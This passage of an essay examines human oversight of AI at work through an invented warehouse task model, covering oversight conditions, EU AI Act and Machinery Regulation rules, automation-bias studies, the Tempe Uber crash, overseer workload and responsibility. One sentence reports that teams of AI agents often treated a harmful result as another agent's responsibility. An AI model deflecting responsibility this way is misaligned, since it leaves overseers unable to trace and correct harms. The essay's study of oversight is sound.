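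Gaube and colleagues turn these into practical questions. Signs of trouble have to reach the overseer, who must then notice them and interpret them correctly. The overseer also needs permission and skill to intervene, and an intervention that works in the time available without unacceptable drawbacks. The table condenses these requirements into five conditions and applies them to the supervisor in the invented warehouse.

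| Condition | The supervisor's position |
|---|---|
| Can see what matters | The dashboard shows scan times but not pain or fatigue |
| Can understand it | A steady 40 seconds per pick looks healthy, and nobody has explained that it can hide exhaustion |
| Has time | The model makes three assignments every two seconds |
| Has the power and authority to act | The supervisor can change an assignment but cannot retrain the model or drop the manager's bonus |
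| Is willing to act | Every override delays an order, and the site manager sees the daily totals |

All five conditions have to hold at once. A better dashboard doesn't help a supervisor who expects a reprimand for late orders, and even a supervisor with full authority can't respond to a worker's sore shoulder if the screen never shows it.

Someone watching assignments as they happen can't easily close most of these gaps, so Gaube and colleagues describe oversight in layers. In real time, an overseer corrects single outputs. In the systemic layer, someone studies how the system behaves over days or weeks and can have it redesigned or retrained. In the compliance layer, someone enforces laws and contracts. A harmful pace is easier to spot over weeks than in real time. A single 40-second pick looks normal, but a safety officer who sorts three months of strain reports by hour of the shift may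 find that most come from the last two hours.

The framework also includes a template for recording who monitors what and who may intervene. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore help find gaps on paper, but nobody has yet compared injuries or errors in organisations that meet the conditions with those in organisations that do not.

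### Approving decisions, monitoring them and setting limits in advance

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for three forms of oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision. A person "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

Requiring approval means that nothing happens without somebody's consent, but it works better for decisions that are rare and serious. In the warehouse, assignments come far too fast for a person to approve each one, and even at a slower rate people start approving out of habit. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) adopts the view that a person who must approve every output is a gate in the process, and that a gate people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at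 all". A manager could, however, personally approve every dismissal, or every cut in the minimum target times, and take a day over each.

An overseer who monitors is outside the process and can change or reverse its output. They may watch live or read the records afterwards. Reading records lets one person cover far more decisions, but by then a picker may already have been hurt.

Of the three, setting limits in advance is the newest as a form of AI oversight. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. She might save little or no work if she had to approve every message, but she could miss a breach of confidentiality if she only read occasional summaries. They propose that she set rules, limits and values beforehand, and specify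 when the agent must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the rules.

According to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, a supervisor of automation plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes, and learns for next time. As automation grows, monitoring gets harder, and more of the supervisor's useful work moves to planning beforehand and learning afterward. In the warehouse, the employer could set minimum target times and have the software refer an assignment to the supervisor whenever the picker has reported pain or a vehicle has blocked the aisle for more than a minute. The supervisor would then see a short list of doubtful cases instead of every assignment.

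Baum and colleagues name four ways this can fail, and all of them could happen here. The employer might set a minimum that is too short. The developer might code "heavy" as 15 kilograms when the employer meant 12. The model might fail to apply the limit, or nobody might read the records. Their account is philosophical, and they report no trial of it. It also overlaps with prevention by design, because an enforced minimum time is an engineering control. The minimum also counts as oversight because a particular person remains responsible for revising it.

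### Two legal designs

The European Union has written two quite different ideas of oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these include systems that evaluate workers' performance or assign tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or traits. The warehouse's model would probably qualify if, for example, it gave more picks to whoever worked fastest. Its developer would have to supply it in such a way that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

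- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

This list covers seeing, understanding and power fairly well, but it does not mention time. It addresses willingness only through awareness of automation bias, and a tired supervisor who is aware of that bias can still accept the system's output without checking it.

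The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Article 14 for systems that manage workers until 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, or if it is meant for public authorities, in which case a later deadline applies. A warehouse that installed its model in mid-2027 could therefore run it for years without Article 14 applying.

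The employer's matching duties are limited. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It sets no minimum time per decision and no maximum number of decisions for one overseer, and it does not protect a supervisor who stops the work. It also lets employers organise their own resources for oversight. Employers must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and tell workers before using it. A developer could make up for much of what Article 26 leaves out by including a maximum caseload in its instructions, but this would make its product more expensive to run than a competitor's. The Act allows EU countries to pass laws that protect workers better.

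Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find Article 14's approach ill-suited to AI agents, because people deploy agents so that they don't have to supervise them closely. Setting limits in advance would help, and Baum and colleagues argue that such limits are compatible with Article 14.

Article 14 does not apply directly to the warehouse's vehicles, because the Omnibus moved machinery into a different part of the Act. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, quotes the official reason as "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector". The vehicles instead come under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. Section 3.2.4 of its Annex III covers the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine, and section 3.3 covers the machine's control system.

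| | Article 14 of the AI Act | Machinery Regulation, Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Example in the warehouse | The task model | The vehicles |
| What the overseer can do | Disregard, override or reverse any output, and stop the system | Stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state |
| What the overseer must be able to see | Enough to monitor the system and interpret its output | A complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, with alerts to danger |
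| Who performs the safety functions | The Article does not settle this | The machine's own control system, even while it carries out a remote order |
| If the oversight tool is inactive | No rule | The machine must not be able to operate |

The regulation also requires an autonomous vehicle to work inside a protected enclosure, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both. These measures, rather than the supervisor, are therefore the pickers' main protection against a collision. A supervisor in a hurry cannot order a vehicle to drive on towards someone its sensors have detected. If the supervisor makes a mistake, the likely result is a needless stop.

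Overriding the task model is riskier, because a supervisor might replace a safe assignment with a dangerous one, such as giving a heavy pick to someone with an injured back. The employer could borrow the machinery rule by applying the hard limit on target times to the supervisor's changes as well as the model's. Then an override could slow the work but never push the pace past the limit.

Section 3.2.4 permits remote actions only while the machine's protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the working area. Read literally, this rule would disable the remote stop when a camera fails, which is when the supervisor might want it most. A sensible manufacturer would make the vehicle stop automatically when the video feed fails.

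The machinery design depends on having a safe state to go to. A vehicle can stand still, and a picker can work without a target time. The safe state is harder to identify for a program that warns nurses of sepsis. If the nurses have come to rely on its warnings, switching it off may leave patients worse off than if the hospital had never bought it.

### Attention and skill fade

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave operators the tasks that the designers could not automate. These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators who seldom run the process by hand get worse at it, yet they take over only when something unusual has happened and the work needs more skill than before. Bainbridge also cited vigilance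 research which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) extends the irony to AI that looks for hazards. A model given one task may leave out an unexpected danger, and a person who trusts the model is poorly placed to notice the omission.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when safety depends on a person's attention. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the operator had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes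 and that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was going 39 miles per hour.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, according to the trade magazine ISHN. At 39 miles per hour, a car covers about 98 metres in that time, but only about 35 centimetres in the 0.02 seconds the operator left herself. In the dark, an attentive driver might have seen Herzberg later than the sensors did, but would probably still have had much more time than the operator. Fortune (2019) reported from the investigators' documents that the software was not programmed to recognise and react to jaywalkers.

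The operator had a steering wheel, brakes and full authority to use them, but she was not paying attention. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors.

The human factors specialist Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to that order. The car had completed the route 72 times without incident, which he says made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and he finds it inexplicable that the investigators then named the operator as the cause. "Inevitable" is probably too strong, since not everyone in that seat would have spent the trip on a phone. But Green has the better starting point for prevention, because Uber could expect some operators to stop paying attention on a route where nothing ever happened, and a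 design that was safe only if every operator stayed attentive was a bad one. Blame is a separate question, which belongs with the ethics of oversight.

People who work with AI may lose skill as well as attention. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

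Gaube and colleagues cite the study as evidence that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. The evidence is worrying, but weaker than a randomized trial. The patients in the two periods may have differed. The centres' total number of examinations, including those assisted by AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so tiredness or haste may explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it within three months, so an employer could not rely on training that staff received years ago.

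### Automation bias in experiments

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that people make when they use an automated aid. They follow wrong advice (an error of commission), or they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it (an error of omission).

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured errors of commission among 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates available. In both rounds, they assessed half the images under time pressure. The AI improved their performance overall, but at a rate of about 7%, experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI.

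Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. On average, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, while those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so an overseer's confidence is a poor guide to how carefully they are checking.

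Other results are similar in size. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review of earlier medical studies that found rates from 6% to 11%, and a meta-analysis in which wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested US Military Academy cadets and members of the public on an identification task and found rates between 3.9% and 9.0%.

These percentages are small, but they cover only cases in which someone reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The warehouse supervisor usually sees the model's assignment first and may never form an independent view. Neither experiment measured errors of omission, which could well matter more in the warehouse because the supervisor looks only at what the software flags.

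The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. If the supervisor has to fill in a form to lengthen a target time but can accept the model's target with one click, some unsafe targets will get through just because correcting them takes more work.

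Overseers can also make a decision less fair, so adding a person to a biased system does not necessarily correct the bias. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) gave people the files of defendants awaiting trial, some with an algorithm's risk score and some without. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the score did not make their decisions more accurate, and that in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

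### Oversight as a job

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, but an overseer may do the work for years. Whether they stay careful depends partly on whether the work is tolerable.

In the 2025 study, Faas and colleagues asked four groups of three people, from psychology and computer science, to check an AI's marking of student tests. Each group had 20 minutes for 82 answers, which is under 15 seconds per answer if one person reads them all. Many participants tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or focus on borderline cases. Afterwards they asked for a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful contribution to the result, and contact with other overseers.

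The 2026 study followed real work over a longer period. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI assistant that 159 students used for their exercises. Every week for three months, alongside teaching and marking, each tutor read at least five conversations between students and the assistant and commented on the assistant's behaviour. Faas and colleagues sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

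The tutors could manage the workload and had enough freedom in how they worked, but they complained that the task was repetitive, that they could not tell whether their comments changed anything, and that it cut them off from the students. One described it as "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Their doubts about their influence were partly justified. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before they were used, and the researchers used them to change the assistant only once, in week nine.

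In the same week, the researchers gave the tutors a new interface. A filter let them choose which conversations to read, which made the work less dull, and a page for sharing odd cases gave them a sense of community. But the tutors still doubted whether their comments mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that this problem lies in the oversight itself, because overseers need to learn what happened after they intervened, and no interface can show them that if the organisation does not act on their interventions.

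Eight tutors on one course cannot represent overseers in general, and little was at stake in a statistics exercise. But the tutors were capable, and only about five conversations a week bored them. The warehouse supervisor may have to review hundreds of assignments in a shift. An employer that assesses the psychosocial hazards of the pickers' work should also assess those of the supervisor's work. Incentives can weaken oversight further. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly instead of thinking about it.

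### The supervisor's arithmetic

Suppose the software flags 400 of the 43,200 assignments in an eight-hour shift, and the supervisor reviews every flagged one. The shift has 28,800 seconds, which leaves 72 seconds for each review. If 2% of the flagged assignments are unsafe, there are eight of them. A supervisor who catches 75% stops six and misses two. Over 21 shifts a week, 42 unsafe assignments get through.

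Now suppose the employer adds a hard limit on target times that removes seven of the eight unsafe assignments before anyone sees them, leaving one per shift. If the supervisor still catches 75%, an unsafe assignment gets through about once every four shifts, or roughly five times a week.

| Safeguard | Unsafe assignments missed per shift | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 168 |
| Supervisor only | 2 | 42 |
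| Two supervisors, each reviewing everything | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Design limit only | 1 | 21 |
| Design limit and one supervisor | 0.25 | 5.25 |

With these numbers, the limit alone does better than the supervisor alone, and adding the limit helps more than hiring a second supervisor. The result for two supervisors is also too optimistic because it assumes that they make mistakes independently, whereas two people looking at the same dashboard will tend to miss the same things.

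The calculation makes other generous assumptions. It assumes that the supervisor takes no breaks, handles no emergencies and is as alert in the eighth hour as in the first. It also assumes that the 400 flagged assignments include every unsafe one, although the software could easily fail to flag some among the other 42,800. Finally, it assumes that the supervisor never overrides a safe assignment by mistake. Overriding 5% of the 392 safe ones would cause about 20 needless changes a shift, which the site manager would soon question.

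The figures in the table also depend on the catch rate staying at 75% when unsafe assignments become rarer. With eight in 400, the supervisor encounters one every hour. With the limit in place, there is only one per shift, and it is probably a difficult case because the limit has removed the obvious ones. If the catch rate fell to 50%, one unsafe assignment would get through every two shifts. That is twice as many as in the table but a quarter of what the supervisor would miss without the limit, so the limit would still be worth adding even if the supervisor became much less vigilant.

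Finally, the supervisor has to review a flagged assignment before the picker starts it. A typical pick takes 40 seconds, so a picker could finish an unsafe one while the supervisor was still considering it. The software would need to hold each flagged assignment and give the picker a different one in the meantime.

### When an overseer makes the system safer

Human supervisors can lose concentration and skill and defer to machines, but even an imperfect supervisor can make work safer. In the table, a supervisor who catches 75% of the unsafe assignments cuts them from eight to two. That percentage is invented, however, and an employer could not assume anything like it in a badly arranged job. The experiments are more useful as a guide to the arrangements under which a person is likely to help.

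An overseer adds most when they have information the system lacks. A supervisor who sees only the model's data can do little more than check its calculations, which a program would do better, but one who walks the floor can see a worker limping, a spill, or a picker reaching for a high shelf without the step stool. Perhaps the employer should halve the 400 reviews by tightening the conditions for flagging, and have the supervisor spend the four hours saved walking the floor.

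The system could also require the supervisor to decide before it shows a recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* summarises evidence that people rely less on an AI's mistakes when they work in this order. For example, the supervisor could look at a picker's last hour and choose a suitable target time before the screen shows the model's. This takes longer, so it suits a few doubtful cases better than 400. Explanations are less dependable because they can increase over-reliance. They reduce it only when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The supervisor can check "This picker has lifted 80 heavy cartons since noon" against the records much more easily than a confidence score of 93%.

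Intervening should be at least as easy as doing nothing. The supervisor could lengthen a target time with one touch, while a request to shorten it would need a written reason. The employer would also have to exclude the supervisor's overrides from any measure of performance, and stop using pay arrangements that give the manager a reason to resent them. Telling the supervisor what happened after a change, for instance that a picker's pain had eased, would provide the feedback that the tutors lacked.

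People need practice to keep their skills. A warehouse could turn off the model that assigns work for one shift a month and let supervisors assign it themselves. Output would fall a little, but the supervisors would still know how to run the floor if the model failed, and they would notice sooner when its assignments looked strange.

An employer can also test how well a supervisor catches unsafe assignments. It could add a few to the review queue, with a block that keeps them from reaching a handset, and count how many the supervisor catches. After 100 such tests, a catch rate of 75% would be accurate to within about 8 or 9 percentage points. The tests might also help supervisors stay vigilant by giving them something to find. The employer would have to tell supervisors about the practice and use the results to improve the job, not to punish them, or the tests would add to their strain.

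Some jobs cannot meet the conditions for effective oversight, however carefully the employer arranges them. If decisions come too fast for anyone to consider, or the overseer has no information beyond what the AI supplies, better training will not solve the problem. The employer then has to make the system safe without relying on human oversight, or limit what the system does.

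## Ethics: responsibility, privacy and workers' say

In the invented warehouse, a wristband that measured fatigue would show the supervisor how tired each picker was, which the dashboard cannot do. It would also give the employer a record of each picker's physical state. Whether analysts should treat that record as a harm depends on whether hazard analysis should cover ethical harms.

### Privacy and fair treatment as losses

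A loss is an outcome that stakeholders would not accept, so ethical harms probably count. Many pickers, for example, would not accept a manager reading their heart rate. The warehouse's list of losses already includes unfair dismissal, and Rismani and colleagues added loss of privacy and autonomy to theirs.

Another, more practical reason is that analysts look only for the causes of losses on their list. A site manager's request for named fatigue scores looks like good supervision unless the list includes lost privacy, in which case the request is an unsafe control action and somebody has to write a constraint to prevent it.

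The main argument against listing privacy and fair treatment as losses, alongside injury, is that it encourages people to trade one for another. Analysts using STPA may rank losses and address the worst first, and injury will nearly always rank above privacy. An employer could then justify almost any surveillance by pointing to a strain it might prevent. The philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do to people in pursuit of a goal, however good the goal is. On this view, an employer may prevent sore backs only in ways that treat workers fairly, even if an unfair method would prevent more of them.

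STPA can accommodate much of this, because it turns each hazard into a constraint without giving it a value to be traded against others. Analysts rank problems to decide which to deal with first, and the ranking does not oblige them to give up one constraint for another. They face a harder choice when two constraints cannot both hold. Hardly anyone would want a miner trapped by a fire to remain anonymous, so privacy cannot be an absolute limit. It is much harder to imagine an emergency that requires an employer to use safety data to decide whom to dismiss. Analysts can therefore list ethical harms as losses, so that they look for the causes, and mark some of the resulting constraints as ones that no safety gain may override.

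### A wristband that detects fatigue

Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) mentions a headband that reads brain waves, detects moments of sleep and immediately alerts the wearer. Suppose the employer at the warehouse wants a wristband that does something similar for pickers.

Someone must first decide who sees the data. *Worker participation and representation* (Molina, Caprile and colleagues, 2024) describes how a Swedish mining company settled this for a different device. In 2013, after an incident had trapped 22 workers underground, the company decided to install a Wi-Fi system that uses tags to show where everyone is. The unions supported the purpose but demanded anonymity, so that nobody could use the system to time breaks or measure individual output. Under the resulting agreements, only designated supervisors may match a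 tag to a name, and only in an emergency.

Fatigue is harder to handle because it occurs on every shift, so "only in an emergency" would rule out most uses. The most private wristband would vibrate for the wearer and store nothing, but the task model would then keep sending the same target times. Another version could send the safety officer the number of alerts in each hour of the shift. This would show that the last two hours are too hard without naming anyone, provided enough people wear the device. According to a summary of EU-OSHA's *Healthy Workplaces Summit* in December 2025, researchers in Germany have taken a similar approach with sensors meant to map where people nearly fall, which a safety officer can use without tracking individuals. A wristband that sent names to the supervisor would help most with one exhausted picker, but would also be the easiest to misuse.

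The consequences of an alert matter as much as who sees it. Suppose that six of the 60 pickers are dangerously tired, and that the wristband detects 80% of such cases but also wrongly flags 10% of the other pickers. It will flag about five tired pickers and about five who are fine. If an alert leads to a ten-minute paid rest, the employer loses about 50 minutes of work to false alarms. If an alert sends people home without pay, about five pickers lose wages because of a measurement error, and tired pickers have a reason to wear the band loosely to avoid detection.

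The freedom to refuse is the hardest condition to meet. At the same EU-OSHA summit, Jovana Karanovic, who runs the organisation Reshaping Work, questioned whether consent means much when a worker's livelihood depends on it. A picker on a temporary contract may well sign any consent form that comes with a wristband. One test is whether workers do refuse and what happens to them afterwards. Molina and colleagues describe a Danish manufacturer that met the first part of this test. It tried out smartwatches for assigning tasks with a few volunteers, who reported back to management and the safety representatives. It then extended the watches only to willing workers, because some found them stressful.

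The wristband also ranks low as a safeguard because it detects exhaustion that longer target times would help to prevent. An employer who buys it before changing the targets sacrifices workers' privacy for a benefit available by other means.

### What responsibility means

When a picker injures her back picking a heavy item, people will ask who was responsible, but they may mean different things by "responsible". The table adapts distinctions from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

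| Sense | Meaning | After the injury |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Someone's act or omission contributed to the outcome | The supervisor accepted the assignment, and the developer's retraining had shortened the target |
| Role | Someone had a duty to prevent the outcome | The employer must keep the pace of work safe |
| Blame | Someone deserves criticism for what they did | A manager read the strain reports and ignored them |
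| Liability | The law can make someone pay or punish them | The employer may owe compensation |

A person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. The supervisor contributed to the injury and had a duty to watch for unsafe assignments. But blame is fair only if the supervisor also could have known about the danger and had a real chance to prevent it. The supervisor had no information about fatigue and no time to check each assignment, so neither condition was met.

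### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names a common pattern in which people hold someone responsible for an action even though that person had limited control over an automated system's behaviour. This can happen without anyone planning it. The crumple zone of a car protects the driver in a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, explains in introducing Elish's work.

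An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, applies the term to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a lost Air France airliner and the safety driver in the Uber crash at Tempe. The legal aftermath at Tempe fits the pattern, as prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She is not a pure example because she was looking at her phone and could have braked, so some blame was fair. The way blame was distributed still supports Elish, because investigators had also faulted the company.

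If the software records every assignment that the warehouse supervisor does not override as "approved", the log of an injury will contain the supervisor's name and a time, and an investigator could easily look no further. The employer could avoid this by recording whether the supervisor opened the assignment, what they saw and how long they had to review it.

### Meaningful human control

Elish's concept identifies unfair blame but does not say what would make blame fair. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase came from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep meaningful control without agreeing what that involved. Their account has two conditions:

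- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects, so that others can trace an outcome back to that person.

The task model fails on tracking because it has no data that would let it respond to a picker's exhaustion, which is a good reason to lengthen her target time. Adding a second supervisor would not fix this. Control in this sense does not require anyone to intervene, so a hard limit based on trials with tired pickers would fix it even with nobody watching. The targets would then reflect the reason for having a limit.

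Tracing also fails. The supervisor did not choose the model and cannot say what last week's retraining changed. The developer understands the model but not the shift, and the site manager, who set the bonus, may never have thought about how it affects the pace. The employer could fix this by appointing one manager to approve the minimum target times, giving that manager the trial results and strain reports, and requiring their signature on each change. This would work only if the manager understood what they were approving.

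The account doesn't settle whose reasons a system should track. A site manager wants high output and a picker wants to protect her back, and a model could track the manager's reason perfectly while ignoring the picker's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track the relevant moral reasons, which excludes pure profit, but somebody still has to decide how much strain on workers is justified to spare customers inconvenience. They also give no threshold for how well a system must track these reasons. Their conditions are more useful for finding what is missing than for certifying that control is sufficient.

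### If everyone is responsible

Systems safety traces accidents to decisions made far from the scene, including those of designers and executives. Critics can object that this lets everyone avoid responsibility. If the developer, the manager, the supervisor and the regulator all contributed, each can blame the other three, and the injured picker gets an explanation but no apology. This worry is realistic, since the teams of AI agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied often treated a harmful result as another agent's responsibility.

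A control structure assigns duties before anything goes wrong. Each constraint has a named controller, who needs the authority and information to enforce it. In the warehouse, the developer must keep retraining from lowering the minimum times, the site manager must not pay people to ignore them, and the supervisor must act on reports of pain. Each duty applies in full regardless of the others, and an investigator can ask about each one separately.

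This answers the objection as it applies to duties, but only partly as it applies to blame. Leveson asks investigators to explain why each action made sense to the person at the time, because people who fear punishment hide what they know. That is good advice for preventing the next injury, but a manager who understood the strain reports and ignored them to protect a bonus has done wrong, and explaining the incentives does not excuse it. An employer can investigate causes first, as long as it later considers blame separately.

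Suppliers are the most likely to be overlooked when responsibility is assigned. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that those who design the technology must be accountable for the new risks. The German commission KAN (2026), which represents workplace safety interests in standards, adds the practical point that unless suppliers have a duty to disclose what they know, employers have to pursue them for the information that a risk assessment needs.

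Some evidence suggests that AI support weakens people's sense of responsibility. In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral Decisions, Agency, and Responsibility* (2025), Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack when bystanders were at risk. The cadets worked without AI, with an AI that favoured attacking and with one that favoured caution. The advice changed their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. However, an indirect measure of their sense of agency rose in the difficult cases, so what people report may not fully reflect what they feel.

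In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had a machine report the rolls and set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% were honest. A site manager who asks a model for more output and leaves it to set the target times is in a similar position, because he never has to tell anyone to rush.

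Both studies used short, artificial tasks, and neither followed overseers at work. The tutors whom Faas and colleagues observed for three months had a different problem. They doubted that their comments changed anything. A supervisor could plausibly have both problems, feeling less responsible because the machine decides and even less so because overrides seem to have no effect.

### Safety tools and prohibited surveillance

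Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems, including those in devices like the wristband, from inferring people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to both employers and suppliers, from recruitment to dismissal. The Act's stated reasons are that the technology is unreliable and that workers are in a weak position to object to it.

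The ban on emotion recognition covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heart rate. The digital rights group CDT (2025) points out that the Act defines emotion recognition by a system's purpose, not its capability. Emotions include anger, boredom and satisfaction, but not physical states such as pain and fatigue. Detecting a smile does not count as emotion recognition unless the system infers a feeling from it.

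The exceptions are narrow under the European Commission's guidelines. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, so an employer cannot use it to prevent fraud or protect property. Therapeutic uses require a certified medical device. The employer must show an explicit need and may not use the data for anything else. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to some products.

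| Product | Probable position under the ban |
|---|---|
| A camera that infers whether pickers are irritated, to rate their attitude | Prohibited |
| A wellness programme that tracks office workers' stress from heart rate | Prohibited, because the guidelines exclude general stress monitoring from the exceptions |
| A sensor that measures a crane driver's stress to prevent accidents | Possibly allowed for safety, if nothing less intrusive would work |
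| A wristband that detects fatigue | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
| A program that detects anger in written messages | Outside the ban, because text is not biometric data |
| A meeting transcriber that can also infer emotions | Unclear, because emotion is a secondary function |

Stress is the hardest case because it has both physical and mental symptoms, and the Act does not classify it. Wolters Kluwer infers from the guidelines that the Commission treats it as an emotion. The same pulse reading could therefore be lawful in a product sold to detect fatigue and unlawful in one sold to detect stress. Commentators also disagree about whether the ban covers intentions, such as a plan to resign. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks it seems not to, whereas Wolters Kluwer and the Dutch data protection authority read it as covering them.

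EU-OSHA's *Enhancing worker health and safety through AI-driven systems*, a discussion paper of April 2026, examines these prohibitions, exceptions and ambiguities specifically for safety products. The Hague University of Applied Sciences, which carried out the study, summarises the result in *AI Act & AI Systems for Occupational Health and Safety*. Safety uses are permitted, but strict limits or bans apply once a system recognises emotions or monitors employees intensively, and in practice the distinction is often "razor-thin". The discussion paper ends with open questions for public debate and gives employers no test to apply.

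It also stresses that complying with the AI Act does not make a device lawful. This matters for the wristband because, read literally, the ban does not cover fatigue detectors. The wristband therefore does not have to meet the conditions of the safety exception, which requires an explicit need and bars other uses. The pickers must rely on other protections, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which limits the use of personal data to the purpose for which it was collected. That law can be effective. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls, partly because employees are in a subordinate position.

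### Workers' participation as a right and as evidence

Workers have a claim to be consulted because they are the ones who get injured, and this holds even if they have nothing to teach the analysts. EU law has recognised this claim since the 1989 Framework Directive, which requires employers to consult workers on safety, including when introducing new technology.

Workers at a Danish manufacturer complained that some robots working near them carried tools such as screwdrivers, which could injure people as the arms moved. Management then used the robots for fewer tasks and in a more controlled setting. A designer looking at the robot's specification might have missed this hazard.

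Molina and colleagues reviewed 34 papers and documents for EU-OSHA and compiled case studies from four countries. They found three obstacles to effective worker representation. First, software that manages workers blends into ordinary tools, so people may not notice it. Second, how the software works is hidden, often because the supplier treats it as a trade secret, and representatives may lack the expertise to understand what they are shown. Third, negotiated solutions are less likely where employers have much more power than workers, as in small firms and food delivery.

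Trust does not ensure that workers understand how their data are used. The Danish workers had strong unions and a say at every stage, yet they knew little about what data the company collected or how managers used it. Workers who take part in decisions can therefore identify hazards they see and feel, such as a screwdriver, but still miss those in the data.

Legal rights gave representatives leverage in several of the cases. The Swedish unions had limited power over the choice of technology, but the mine needed their agreement to run its semi-autonomous vehicles at night. In Germany, a 2021 law lets a works council, the elected body that represents employees, call in an expert on AI at the company's expense. Spain requires employers to tell representatives which variables an algorithm uses and their weights, but not to hand over the source code. With that information, a picker's representative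 could discover that the model does not include the hour of the shift.

Workers own two Spanish delivery cooperatives and chose their rules. Riders can decline an order without penalty and may cycle for no more than three hours a day, which the cooperatives consider the limit for exertion. The two cooperatives have fewer than 40 workers between them, so they are weak evidence of what a large platform could afford.

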